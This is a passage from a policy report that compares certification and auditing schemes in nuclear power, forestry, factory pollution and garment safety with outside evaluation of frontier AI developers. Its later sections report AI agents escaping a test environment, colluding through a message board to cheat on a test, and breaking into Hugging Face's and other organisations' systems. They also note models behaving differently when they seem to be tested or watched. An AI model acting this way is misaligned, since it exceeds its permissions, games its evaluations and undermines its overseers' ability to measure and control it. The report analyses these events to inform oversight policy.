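Sainsbury's, then the world's largest retailer of Fairtrade products, announced a similar change in May 2017. As a pilot, it would replace the Fairtrade mark on its own-brand tea with the words "Fairly Traded". The supermarket said its programme would give growers better data, more tailored advice and longer-term support, and that they would still receive a minimum price and a premium. However, to get the premium, growers would have to apply to a foundation that Sainsbury's had set up, instead of deciding for themselves how to spend the money.

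Fairtrade's African producer network objected that Sainsbury's new programme would take power away from farmers. The Fairtrade Foundation refused to take part, and campaigners complained that shoppers would confuse "Fairly Traded" with "Fairtrade". Sainsbury's may well have been right that some growers needed advice more than a label. But the growers' complaint was about who controlled the money and the rules, so an independent audit would not have addressed it.

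Both companies presented their programmes as improvements, and neither simply returned to unchecked promises. These changes also differ from Anthropic's in 2026, when the company dropped its central safety promise and so weakened a code that had always been first-party.

Producers also leave certification. The world's certified coffee area fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2021, mainly because less land was certified under a scheme called 4C. Marx and colleagues think this may be because 4C had made its standard stricter. Another reason to leave is that farmers often can't sell all their certified coffee as certified, so they pay for audits without getting a higher price for the whole crop. Marx and colleagues also cite a 20-year study of the FSC that found growth in some countries but stagnation or decline in others, depending partly on competition from other schemes.

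In some industries, most producers have never joined a certification scheme. Sun reports that only 1.5 percent of the world's soybean area met at least one certification standard, and estimates for bananas, farmed fish and sugarcane were below 10 percent.

### A second-party scheme that stayed one

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other companies with nuclear plants realised that another accident at any plant might lead the public and the government to shut down every plant. Before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American commercial reactor operator has joined. Joseph Rees named his history of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this shared danger.

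INPO writes standards for running a plant well and sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. The team includes INPO's own staff and experienced people from other companies' plants. Over about two weeks, they watch operators at work, read maintenance records and question managers. An engineer who runs a similar reactor will notice a sloppy shift handover that an ordinary auditor might miss.

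INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the rating confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare. A chief executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face colleagues whose plants he is putting at risk. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can also cost the company money.

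Rees also stresses the role of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, inspects them and can close them. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other companies worked much better once the Commission had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two most senior executives soon left.

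The plants' safety record improved greatly in the years after INPO began, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission held up INPO as a model and recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute. INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. INPO has also missed serious problems. Neither it nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

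INPO and the early Responsible Care programme were both second-party schemes, but they worked very differently. Under Responsible Care, chemical companies assessed themselves, and their association never expelled anyone. Nuclear operators in INPO let competent outsiders inspect their plants, and a bad result had consequences for the people in charge. A chemical company would probably have gained more from replacing self-assessment with INPO's kind of inspection than it did from certifying its management system, even though certification ranks higher in the party typology.

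Independent certification would also have drawbacks for INPO. Its supporters argue that staff admit mistakes more readily when the report will not appear in a newspaper, and certifiers from outside the industry would have trouble matching the inspectors' experience. But this secrecy also means that people who live near a plant cannot find out its rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Commission to withhold INPO reports that a campaign group had requested.

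That secrecy is easier to accept because the Commission does its own inspections and publishes the results. Like INPO, the Frontier Model Forum has a small membership with a shared reputation to protect, but it does not inspect its members, and no federal agency licenses their models. If the Forum copied only INPO's confidentiality, the public would have neither a certificate nor a regulator's report.

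## Does independent certification change what firms do?

Independent certification sometimes changes what firms do, but by less than a comparison of certified and uncertified firms suggests. Firms that already behave well are often the most likely to apply for a certificate, so many would perform well without one. Studies that account for this find gains from some schemes and none from others. The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment in India that changed who chose and paid them. The auditors became much more honest, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

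### Why certified firms look better

A participant in the National Research Council's workshop on certification said that certification appeals mainly to the top performers in a market. Suppose that 100 timber companies work in a region where no certificate is available yet. Twenty careful companies leave strips of trees averaging 28 metres wide along their streams, and the other 80 leave 10 metres. A new scheme then requires 30 metres, and only the careful companies apply. In the same year, a newspaper campaign persuades every company to leave one more metre than it otherwise would have.

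| Average strip (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 companies that became certified | 28 m | 30 m | 2 m |
| 80 companies that did not | 10 m | 11 m | 1 m |

After certification, the certified companies left strips 19 metres wider than the uncertified companies did, but most of that gap already existed. The certified companies had widened their strips by only 2 metres. The uncertified companies widened theirs by 1 metre over the same period because of the newspaper campaign, and subtracting that change leaves 1 metre as the estimated effect of the certificate. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it is accurate only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the certified companies, being more careful, were already widening their strips faster than the rest, the certificate may not have caused even that metre.

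Selection can also make a scheme look worse than it is. Members of Responsible Care already polluted more than non-members before they joined, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have made the scheme look responsible for the difference.

If firms were chosen for certification at random, the certified and uncertified groups would be alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. Certifiers can hardly award certificates at random, so researchers usually compare certified firms with similar uncertified ones. They also need an outcome they can measure, and the National Research Council notes that the fish saved by a marine standard are hard to count.

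### Two studies of certificates

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) compared toxic emissions at about 3,000 American industrial plants, modelling each plant's decision to seek certification to allow for selection. Plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions by more than other plants did, although the standard sets no limit on pollution and doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

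This is hard to reconcile with the research on Responsible Care, which found no discernible drop in emissions after the chemical association made a similar certificate compulsory. The results may differ because plants chose whether to adopt ISO 14001. Managers who volunteer for an audit may already want to cut pollution, and a statistical model can adjust for that motivation only to the extent that it is captured in the data.

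*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter, 2018) matched forests in Mexico that had Forest Stewardship Council certificates with similar forests that did not, and compared how deforestation changed in each group. It detected no difference due to certification. Certification may still have improved how crews fell trees and how companies treat workers, which the Council's standard also covers but deforestation figures don't measure. The certified forests may also have had little deforestation to prevent, since an owner who plans to turn a forest into pasture has no reason to pay for a forestry audit.

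### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of running the same outside audit. Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, had required heavily polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke.

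The audit rules included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a licence, which they could lose for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

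The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial in 2009 and 2010 that covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose which plants would move to a new system.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Pays the auditor** | The plant, at a price the two agree on | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
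| **Checks the auditor** | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20 percent of readings without warning |
| **Rewards accuracy** | Nobody | The central fund, which pays 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the usual system. This let the researchers compare what auditors had reported with what the plants were releasing.

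Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. An invented reading in that band costs nothing to produce and makes the plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously good.

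Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges found it. The new system cut this gap by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they were randomly assigned to, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

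When the researchers measured pollution at the plants about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could also be due to chance.

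These results are consistent because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. In over 70 percent of cases where its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the plant received a closure warning or had its electricity cut off. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was below 10 percent. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, and on average they did not reduce their pollution.

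The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few plants under the usual system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimated effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still make up the numbers if nobody repeated the readings, and lenient auditors would keep getting hired without random assignment. They also warn that the effect might fade over time if the colleges began to collude with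 the auditors.

In every market they knew of, firms hired their own auditors. The Fair Labor Association had been an exception since 2002, when it began choosing the monitors for clothing factories.

### What factory auditors write down

Most audits of clothing and toy factories are customer checks made on behalf of a brand. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. They covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, on matters such as child labour, pay and fire safety. The study compared audits of the same factory, so differences between good and bad factories could not distort the results.

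| Difference between audits | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The visit was a surprise | No clear difference |
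| The team followed an outside protocol | No clear difference |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the last. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference, so training in specific skills, such as spotting a doctored payroll, seems to matter more than general education.

The effect of payment looks small next to the one in Gujarat. When suppliers paid, auditors recorded about 5.9 violations instead of 6.5. But nobody repeated these audits, so the study can't show how many violations auditors missed under either arrangement. Who paid wasn't random either, although brands nearly always made that decision, and interviews gave no sign that they based it on a factory's record. It's also unclear why returning auditors record fewer violations. They may have grown friendly with the managers, or they may keep checking the same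 things and miss new problems.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed 259 people, according to Forensic Architecture's *The Ali Enterprises Factory Fire*. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate for SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions.

On paper, the arrangement was a strong form of third-party certification. Social Accountability International, a non-profit, wrote the standard, SA8000, and a related body accredited the certifiers. One of them, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate on 20 August. But *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, published by the Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of labour groups, reports that RINA never visited the factory. It had subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, which had no accreditation for SA8000 and approved an unusually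 high share of factories in Pakistan.

The audit ran from 22 June to 5 July and included ten days at the factory, according to a RINA statement quoted in Kamal's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*. To earn the certificate, a factory had to meet requirements in nine areas, including health and safety. The audit report recorded enough fire extinguishers, clear passages to the exits, and exits "kept unlocked while employees are inside".

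According to Clean Clothes Campaign's summary, a federal investigation after the fire found no fire alarms. Two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and the windows had bars. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Survivors said that managers had threatened to dismiss workers who did not lie to the auditors about conditions.

A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but the arson doesn't explain why so many people were unable to get out. ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany* describes a computer simulation which indicated that a few more exits, accessible stairs and marked escape routes would have saved many lives. ECCHR, the legal group that commissioned the simulation, was supporting a lawsuit against the German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer.

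RINA maintains that the factory complied at the time of the audit and that conditions had changed by the day of the fire, according to a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This could be true of the exits, since anyone can lock a door after an inspector leaves. It is less convincing for the mezzanine, which campaigners say was clearly visible at the entrance to one of the buildings.

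RINA suspended SA8000 audits in Pakistan after the fire, and the accreditation body later banned subcontracting there. In 2018 survivors, unions and campaign groups complained to an Italian government office that handles disputes about multinational companies. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, reports that RINA refused to sign the mediated settlement. The office recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture to the victims' families, without implying that it was liable. By 2022 RINA had updated its checks on risk and given money to a school in Lahore, but had made no such gesture.

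The factory fire in Pakistan shows that accreditation is of little use if it covers the company that signs the certificate but not the people who inspect the building. ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* also blames incentives that are common in the industry. Auditors compete on price, and a supplier that wants a certificate without spending money on improvements has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. A single disaster can't show how often certificates are wrong, however, and the absence of fires at thousands of other certified factories doesn't show that their certificates were right.

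### Which conditions carry over to AI?

Outside checks have worked best when the checker's income did not depend on a good result, someone else repeated part of the work, and a bad result could hurt the firm.

Independent pay would be the easiest feature to copy. AI developers could contribute to a common fund, and a body they do not control could assign the evaluators. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own evaluators. The main obstacle is a shortage of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model. They also need time to learn how each developer works. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Factory auditors who returned to a site recorded fewer violations, so an organisation with a long assignment could regularly replace some of the people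 it sends.

Repeat checks would be easy for some AI safety measures. If a developer keeps a copy of the model, a second team can ask it the same 500 dangerous questions and count the refusals. This is easier than retesting a factory's chimney ten days later, when the factory may be burning a different fuel. A second team could also confirm that a monitor was running or that only certain employees could copy the model's weights.

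Dangerous capabilities are much harder to measure than smoke, which has a standard test method and a legal limit in milligrams of particles. If a model does badly on a test of weapons knowledge, it may lack the knowledge, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. A second team using the same methods could easily repeat the first team's mistake. A success is much better evidence, because a model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test clearly has the ability to do so. An evaluator can therefore be more confident in certifying that a safeguard withstood a specified attack than in certifying that a model lacks an ability.

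Penalties are the hardest part of Gujarat's audit system to copy for AI. Honest audits reduced pollution there because firms knew the regulator cut off the electricity of the worst offenders. No comparable authority acts on what AI evaluators find, and developers have seldom documented a response to adverse findings. Better incentives for evaluators would probably make their reports more accurate, but might not change what developers do.

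An outside body could run an experiment like Gujarat's on evaluations rather than companies, since there are only about a dozen frontier developers, too few to divide into two groups. It could pick a fifth of the evaluations at random and ask a different team to repeat them on the same saved model, telling the original evaluators in advance that this would happen. The results would at least show how often two competent teams disagree.

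## What would lead an AI developer to accept outside certification?

An AI developer has a commercial reason to accept outside certification if it expects to gain more from the certificate than it would lose through audits, delay, disclosure and the risk of failing. There is little sign that buyers, insurers or investors yet offer frontier developers enough to make a strict safety certificate worthwhile. Accidents have had more effect. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much closer access, but neither agreed to meet a standard that someone else would write and enforce.

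### A simple decision rule

Suppose that a developer could apply for a certificate showing that its models meet an outside safety standard. If it cared only about money, it would apply when

G > C + p × L

G is the gain from holding the certificate, in extra sales, cheaper insurance and goodwill. C is the cost of the audit, of any delay to a release and of disclosing secrets. p is the chance of failing. L is the loss from failing, which includes the gain the developer misses and the damage to its reputation.

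In this invented example, the certificate is worth $100 million, and the audit, delay and disclosure cost $40 million. A developer that fails forgoes the $100 million and loses another $200 million in business when the failure becomes public, so L is $300 million. The chance of failing is 10 percent for a careful developer and 60 percent for a careless one.

| Invented numbers, in $ millions | Gain | Careful developer's expected cost | Careless developer's expected cost | Who applies |
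|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict certifier, buyers care** | 100 | 40 + 10% × 300 = 70 | 40 + 60% × 300 = 220 | Only the careful one |
| **Lax certifier, buyers care** | 100 | 40 + 1% × 300 = 43 | 40 + 5% × 300 = 55 | Both |
| **Strict certifier, buyers don't care** | 10 | 40 + 10% × 210 = 61 | 40 + 60% × 210 = 166 | Neither |

If the certifier is strict and buyers are interested, the certificate lets buyers tell the two developers apart. It can also give a developer a reason to improve its safeguards. A developer with a 30 percent chance of failing would not apply, because its expected cost of applying is $130 million. But if spending $15 million on better safeguards cut that chance to 10 percent, its total expected cost would fall to $85 million, and it would apply.

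If the certifier is lax, both developers get the certificate, so buyers can't use it to tell them apart. Once buyers realise this, the certificate loses most of its value, and even an easy audit is no longer worth $40 million. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group CDT, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

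Letting developers keep failures secret has a similar effect. If a developer could hide a bad result, it would lose only the $100 million it had hoped to gain. The careless developer's expected cost would then be 40 + 60% × 100 = $100 million, so it might as well apply. The terms of publication therefore matter a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although it redacted nothing. When Anthropic gave up that veto for METR's embedded team in October, it accepted a larger possible loss from a bad report.

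### Members share a reputation

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat a voluntary scheme as a club whose members meet a standard in return for the use of the club's good name. One member's use of the name doesn't limit the others' use, and the club can stop outsiders from using it. To join the ISO 14001 club, a firm had to set up a management system and have it audited, which cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site.

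A club has to attract members and then stop them from shirking. If six developers share a certificate and one skips its tests, that developer saves the full cost of the tests, while all six share the damage to the certificate's reputation. Regulators and plant managers repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits helped prevent shirking.

Strict rules also protect a certification scheme's reputation, but they deter firms that would have joined a less demanding one. Coglianese and Nash study this tension in *Government Clubs*, which looks at schemes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. A scheme's benefit depends on how many firms join as well as what it requires of them. Participation may matter even more in AI, because one careless developer outside the scheme could cause a catastrophe by itself. A strict scheme that included only the two most careful developers would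 leave most of that danger in place.

Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on about 3,700 American plants, of which 4 percent had joined ISO 14001 by the end of 2001. They estimated that joining cut the time a plant spent in breach of clean-air rules by about 25 days a year. A plant that had been in breach half the time had a predicted 1.8 percent chance of joining, compared with about 1 percent for a plant that had always complied or never complied.

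Plants with spotless records may have had little to gain from certification, so the careful developer in the example might not apply either if everyone already trusted it. Plants that the government inspected more often were also more likely to join, perhaps to reassure an agency with power over them.

Prakash and Potoski add in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that firms' estimates of costs and benefits depend on their economic and political surroundings. For an AI developer, those include its customers, insurers, investors, critics, staff and rivals.

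### Buyers and insurers

A large customer can make a certificate a condition of doing business. Ford, for example, required its suppliers to get ISO 14001 certificates, so a supplier had to weigh the price of an audit against the loss of its contract. Governments can do the same. To sell cloud services to US federal agencies, companies normally need a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme, and accredited private assessors do much of the checking.

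Anthropic already holds certificates for information security and AI management, probably in part because of its business customers. But a bank that buys access to a model worries mainly about its own documents and systems. The safeguards Anthropic announced for business customers in September 2026 fit this pattern. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining customers' data.

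If a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the bank's customers, so the bank has little reason to pay more for a certificate that covers this risk. A government has a better reason, because it is responsible for public safety as well as its own computers. But no agency can require a certificate for frontier safety yet, because no such certificate exists.

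Insurers can charge less for a certified product or refuse to cover an uncertified one. The insurer of American nuclear operators already requires them to belong to the industry's inspection scheme. In AI, the start-up behind AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, combines certification with insurance. Other insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked American regulators in late 2025 to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A company that lost cover this way might agree to an audit to get it back.

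Insurance works less well for the worst accidents. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $300 billion. The insurer therefore has a reason to demand precautions against ordinary accidents, but no extra reason to prevent the catastrophes that safety frameworks mostly address.

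### Investors and campaigners

An accident could lead to lawsuits or a government ban, so investors might want an outsider's opinion before they buy shares. But investors also profit from speed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row, and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. An investor who believes that figure will think a delay of a few months is very expensive.

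The share sale did bring out some information, since Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so they have a strong reason to write a prospectus carefully. But this was still Anthropic's account of itself, and there is no sign that investors required outside certification before buying the shares.

Campaigners can threaten a company's reputation or persuade its customers to act. Forest campaigners were most successful when they targeted Home Depot, which had a reputation to protect and could buy wood from other suppliers. AI campaigners have not found a similarly large customer that would drop a developer for lacking a certificate. Anthropic paused new releases days after more than 1,000 people signed a statement about the risks it was taking. The statement may have influenced the decision, although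 companies usually take longer than a few days to make one like it. The pause was not a step towards certification.

Many critics also want something other than a private scheme. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Joining a club that the industry helped to design will earn a developer little goodwill from people who oppose self-policing.

### Staff and rivals

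Developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. In the second part of his essay, Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. He believes customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

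This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals. The mechanism is still believable, because a developer that loses five leading researchers can't easily replace them. But it would encourage certification only if recruits cared specifically about outside checks. Some people in the field clearly do, including the former OpenAI safety researchers who objected to the terms of that company's pilot.

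Developers compare their arrangements for outside evaluators, although frontier safety does not yet have two rival certificates, as timber did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and Karpf reports that Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. OpenAI's pilot fell short of Altman's promise, so Anthropic's example seems to have only partly changed what OpenAI does. A published standard for evaluators' access would have made the remaining gap harder to ignore.

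### Did the 2026 incidents prompt outside checks?

An accident at one company can make the public distrust a whole industry, as the Bhopal disaster did with the chemical industry. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had used a message board to cheat on their test. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face to try to get the answers.

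Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company searched its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Meta disclosed an incident in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
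|---|---|
| February–March | METR assesses the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during its own tests |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, publish their investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
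| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth break-in and an agreement for METR to investigate |
| 12 September | Amodei and Altman promise to embed outside evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has started work inside the company |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces its four embedded assessors |

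The incidents led directly to some of these checks. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's own incidents and the one that the British institute had found, and announces plans for an independent review by METR. Anthropic then signed an eight-week agreement that gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff.

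The review was useful before METR had finished it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found these while gathering transcripts for METR, and the fourth break-in was among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

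The best evidence of what led to embedded evaluators is what Amodei wrote. He says he wants to slow down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He presents embedded evaluators as the first step, because outsiders need to verify any promise to slow down. When Anthropic announced METR's access a month later, it cited this commitment and the White House accord. The link to OpenAI's pilot is less direct. OpenAI tied the pilot to the accord, and Mascellino connects the accord's wording on models that hack other systems to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

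But outside assessment had started well before July. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and catch blind spots. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. Some form of closer access might therefore have come without any accident, and the incidents more likely brought it forward and improved the terms. Before October, METR's reviewers had worked from Anthropic's own report when reviewing the section on misaligned models, and Jurkovic and colleagues call that review "relatively lightweight".

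All four companies had an incident, but only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have embedded evaluators. Both had publicly promised to do so, and the other two apparently had not. Four companies are too few to separate the effects of the incident, the promise and each company's earlier attitude to outside testing.

OpenAI also controlled the scope of the first investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research were to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But Jackson and Ford report that an internal OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, more than a month before 7 July.

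A short investigation can give the public basic facts quickly, but it may not explain why the models behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for a fuller investigation, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A developer that agreed to this in advance would have much less control over what became known after an accident.

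### What pushes the other way

Delay may be the largest cost. If an audit in the example held back a release for two extra months, and each month cost $50 million in lost sales, the careful developer's expected cost would rise from $70 million to $170 million, and it would no longer apply for certification. Most of the extra cost would disappear if its rivals had to wait as well. This is one reason Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards, though antitrust law makes some agreements risky.

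Developers may also resist outside scrutiny because it can expose information they want to keep secret. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of the METR report on its research speed. A certificate might suit a secretive company better than a long report, since a "pass" reveals very little to rivals. But the public would learn equally little, so it would have to trust the certifier more.

Few people are qualified to be that certifier. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, and that auditors need to talk to people because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Yet auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may find it hard to criticise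 them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Developers may also try to buy their assessors. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Such a purchase would leave the industry with one fewer independent assessor, when it already has very few.

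Even a good team can get a misleading result. Transluce found in August that models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies. Krywko reports that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. With such an unreliable test, a careful developer might fail by bad luck and a careless one might pass, so both have less reason to take the certificate seriously.

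Developers that stay outside the scheme can also take sales from those that join. Some Chinese developers would probably reject a certificate run by three American companies, and Amodei leaves cooperation with authoritarian governments to the last of his three steps. Users can also remove the safeguards from open models, and a certifier that withdraws a model's certificate can't recall the copies.

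Finally, a developer may not need a certificate to sell. Anthropic was preparing its share sale in the same weeks that it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. If a developer lacks the computing power to meet existing demand for its model, a certificate can't add many sales. It may protect future sales, but a company racing its competitors may not plan that far ahead.

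### Which pressures look strong enough?

Accidents, competition for staff and rivals' promises together seem strong enough to make the leading companies admit outside evaluators. Within four months of the first disclosure, two developers had accepted checks that neither had allowed before. But these pressures reward a company for appearing open to scrutiny, and it can get most of that benefit without giving any evaluator the power to fail it. The pressures may also weaken if a year passes without another serious incident.

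Business customers and insurers could probably support a narrower certificate covering security against theft and safeguards against common kinds of misuse. Customers care about both, testers can measure them reasonably well, and a developer with good security has little chance of failing. Neither group has much reason to pay for assurance that a model won't escape control during training. Investors and campaigners are harder to judge, because investors want speed as well as safety and many campaigners would prefer a law.

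A government buyer is the most promising source of pressure for a stricter certificate. If a large government bought only from certified developers, all of them would gain more from certification at once, and a developer could delay a release knowing that its main rivals faced the same test. This rule would not affect developers that don't sell to governments, and the government would first need a standard worth requiring. A much worse accident could also suddenly change developers' calculations, but legislators might then impose an audit before the industry had agreed on one.

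## What changes when the law requires an outside audit?

A compulsory outside audit makes it harder for an AI developer to break its own safety framework unnoticed, but the developer still decides most of what the framework promises. Illinois is the first American state to require such an audit, every year from 2028. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework but not to have it audited. The European Union asks for outside tests of models in a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. None of these jurisdictions sets a common level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

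### From a published framework to a yearly audit

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly audit. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but does not require an audit. According to the Governor of California (2025), the law also creates a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and sets a civil penalty that the Attorney General can enforce. The state can now take a developer to court for breaking its own framework, where previously the developer risked little more than embarrassment.

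*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. One difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden.

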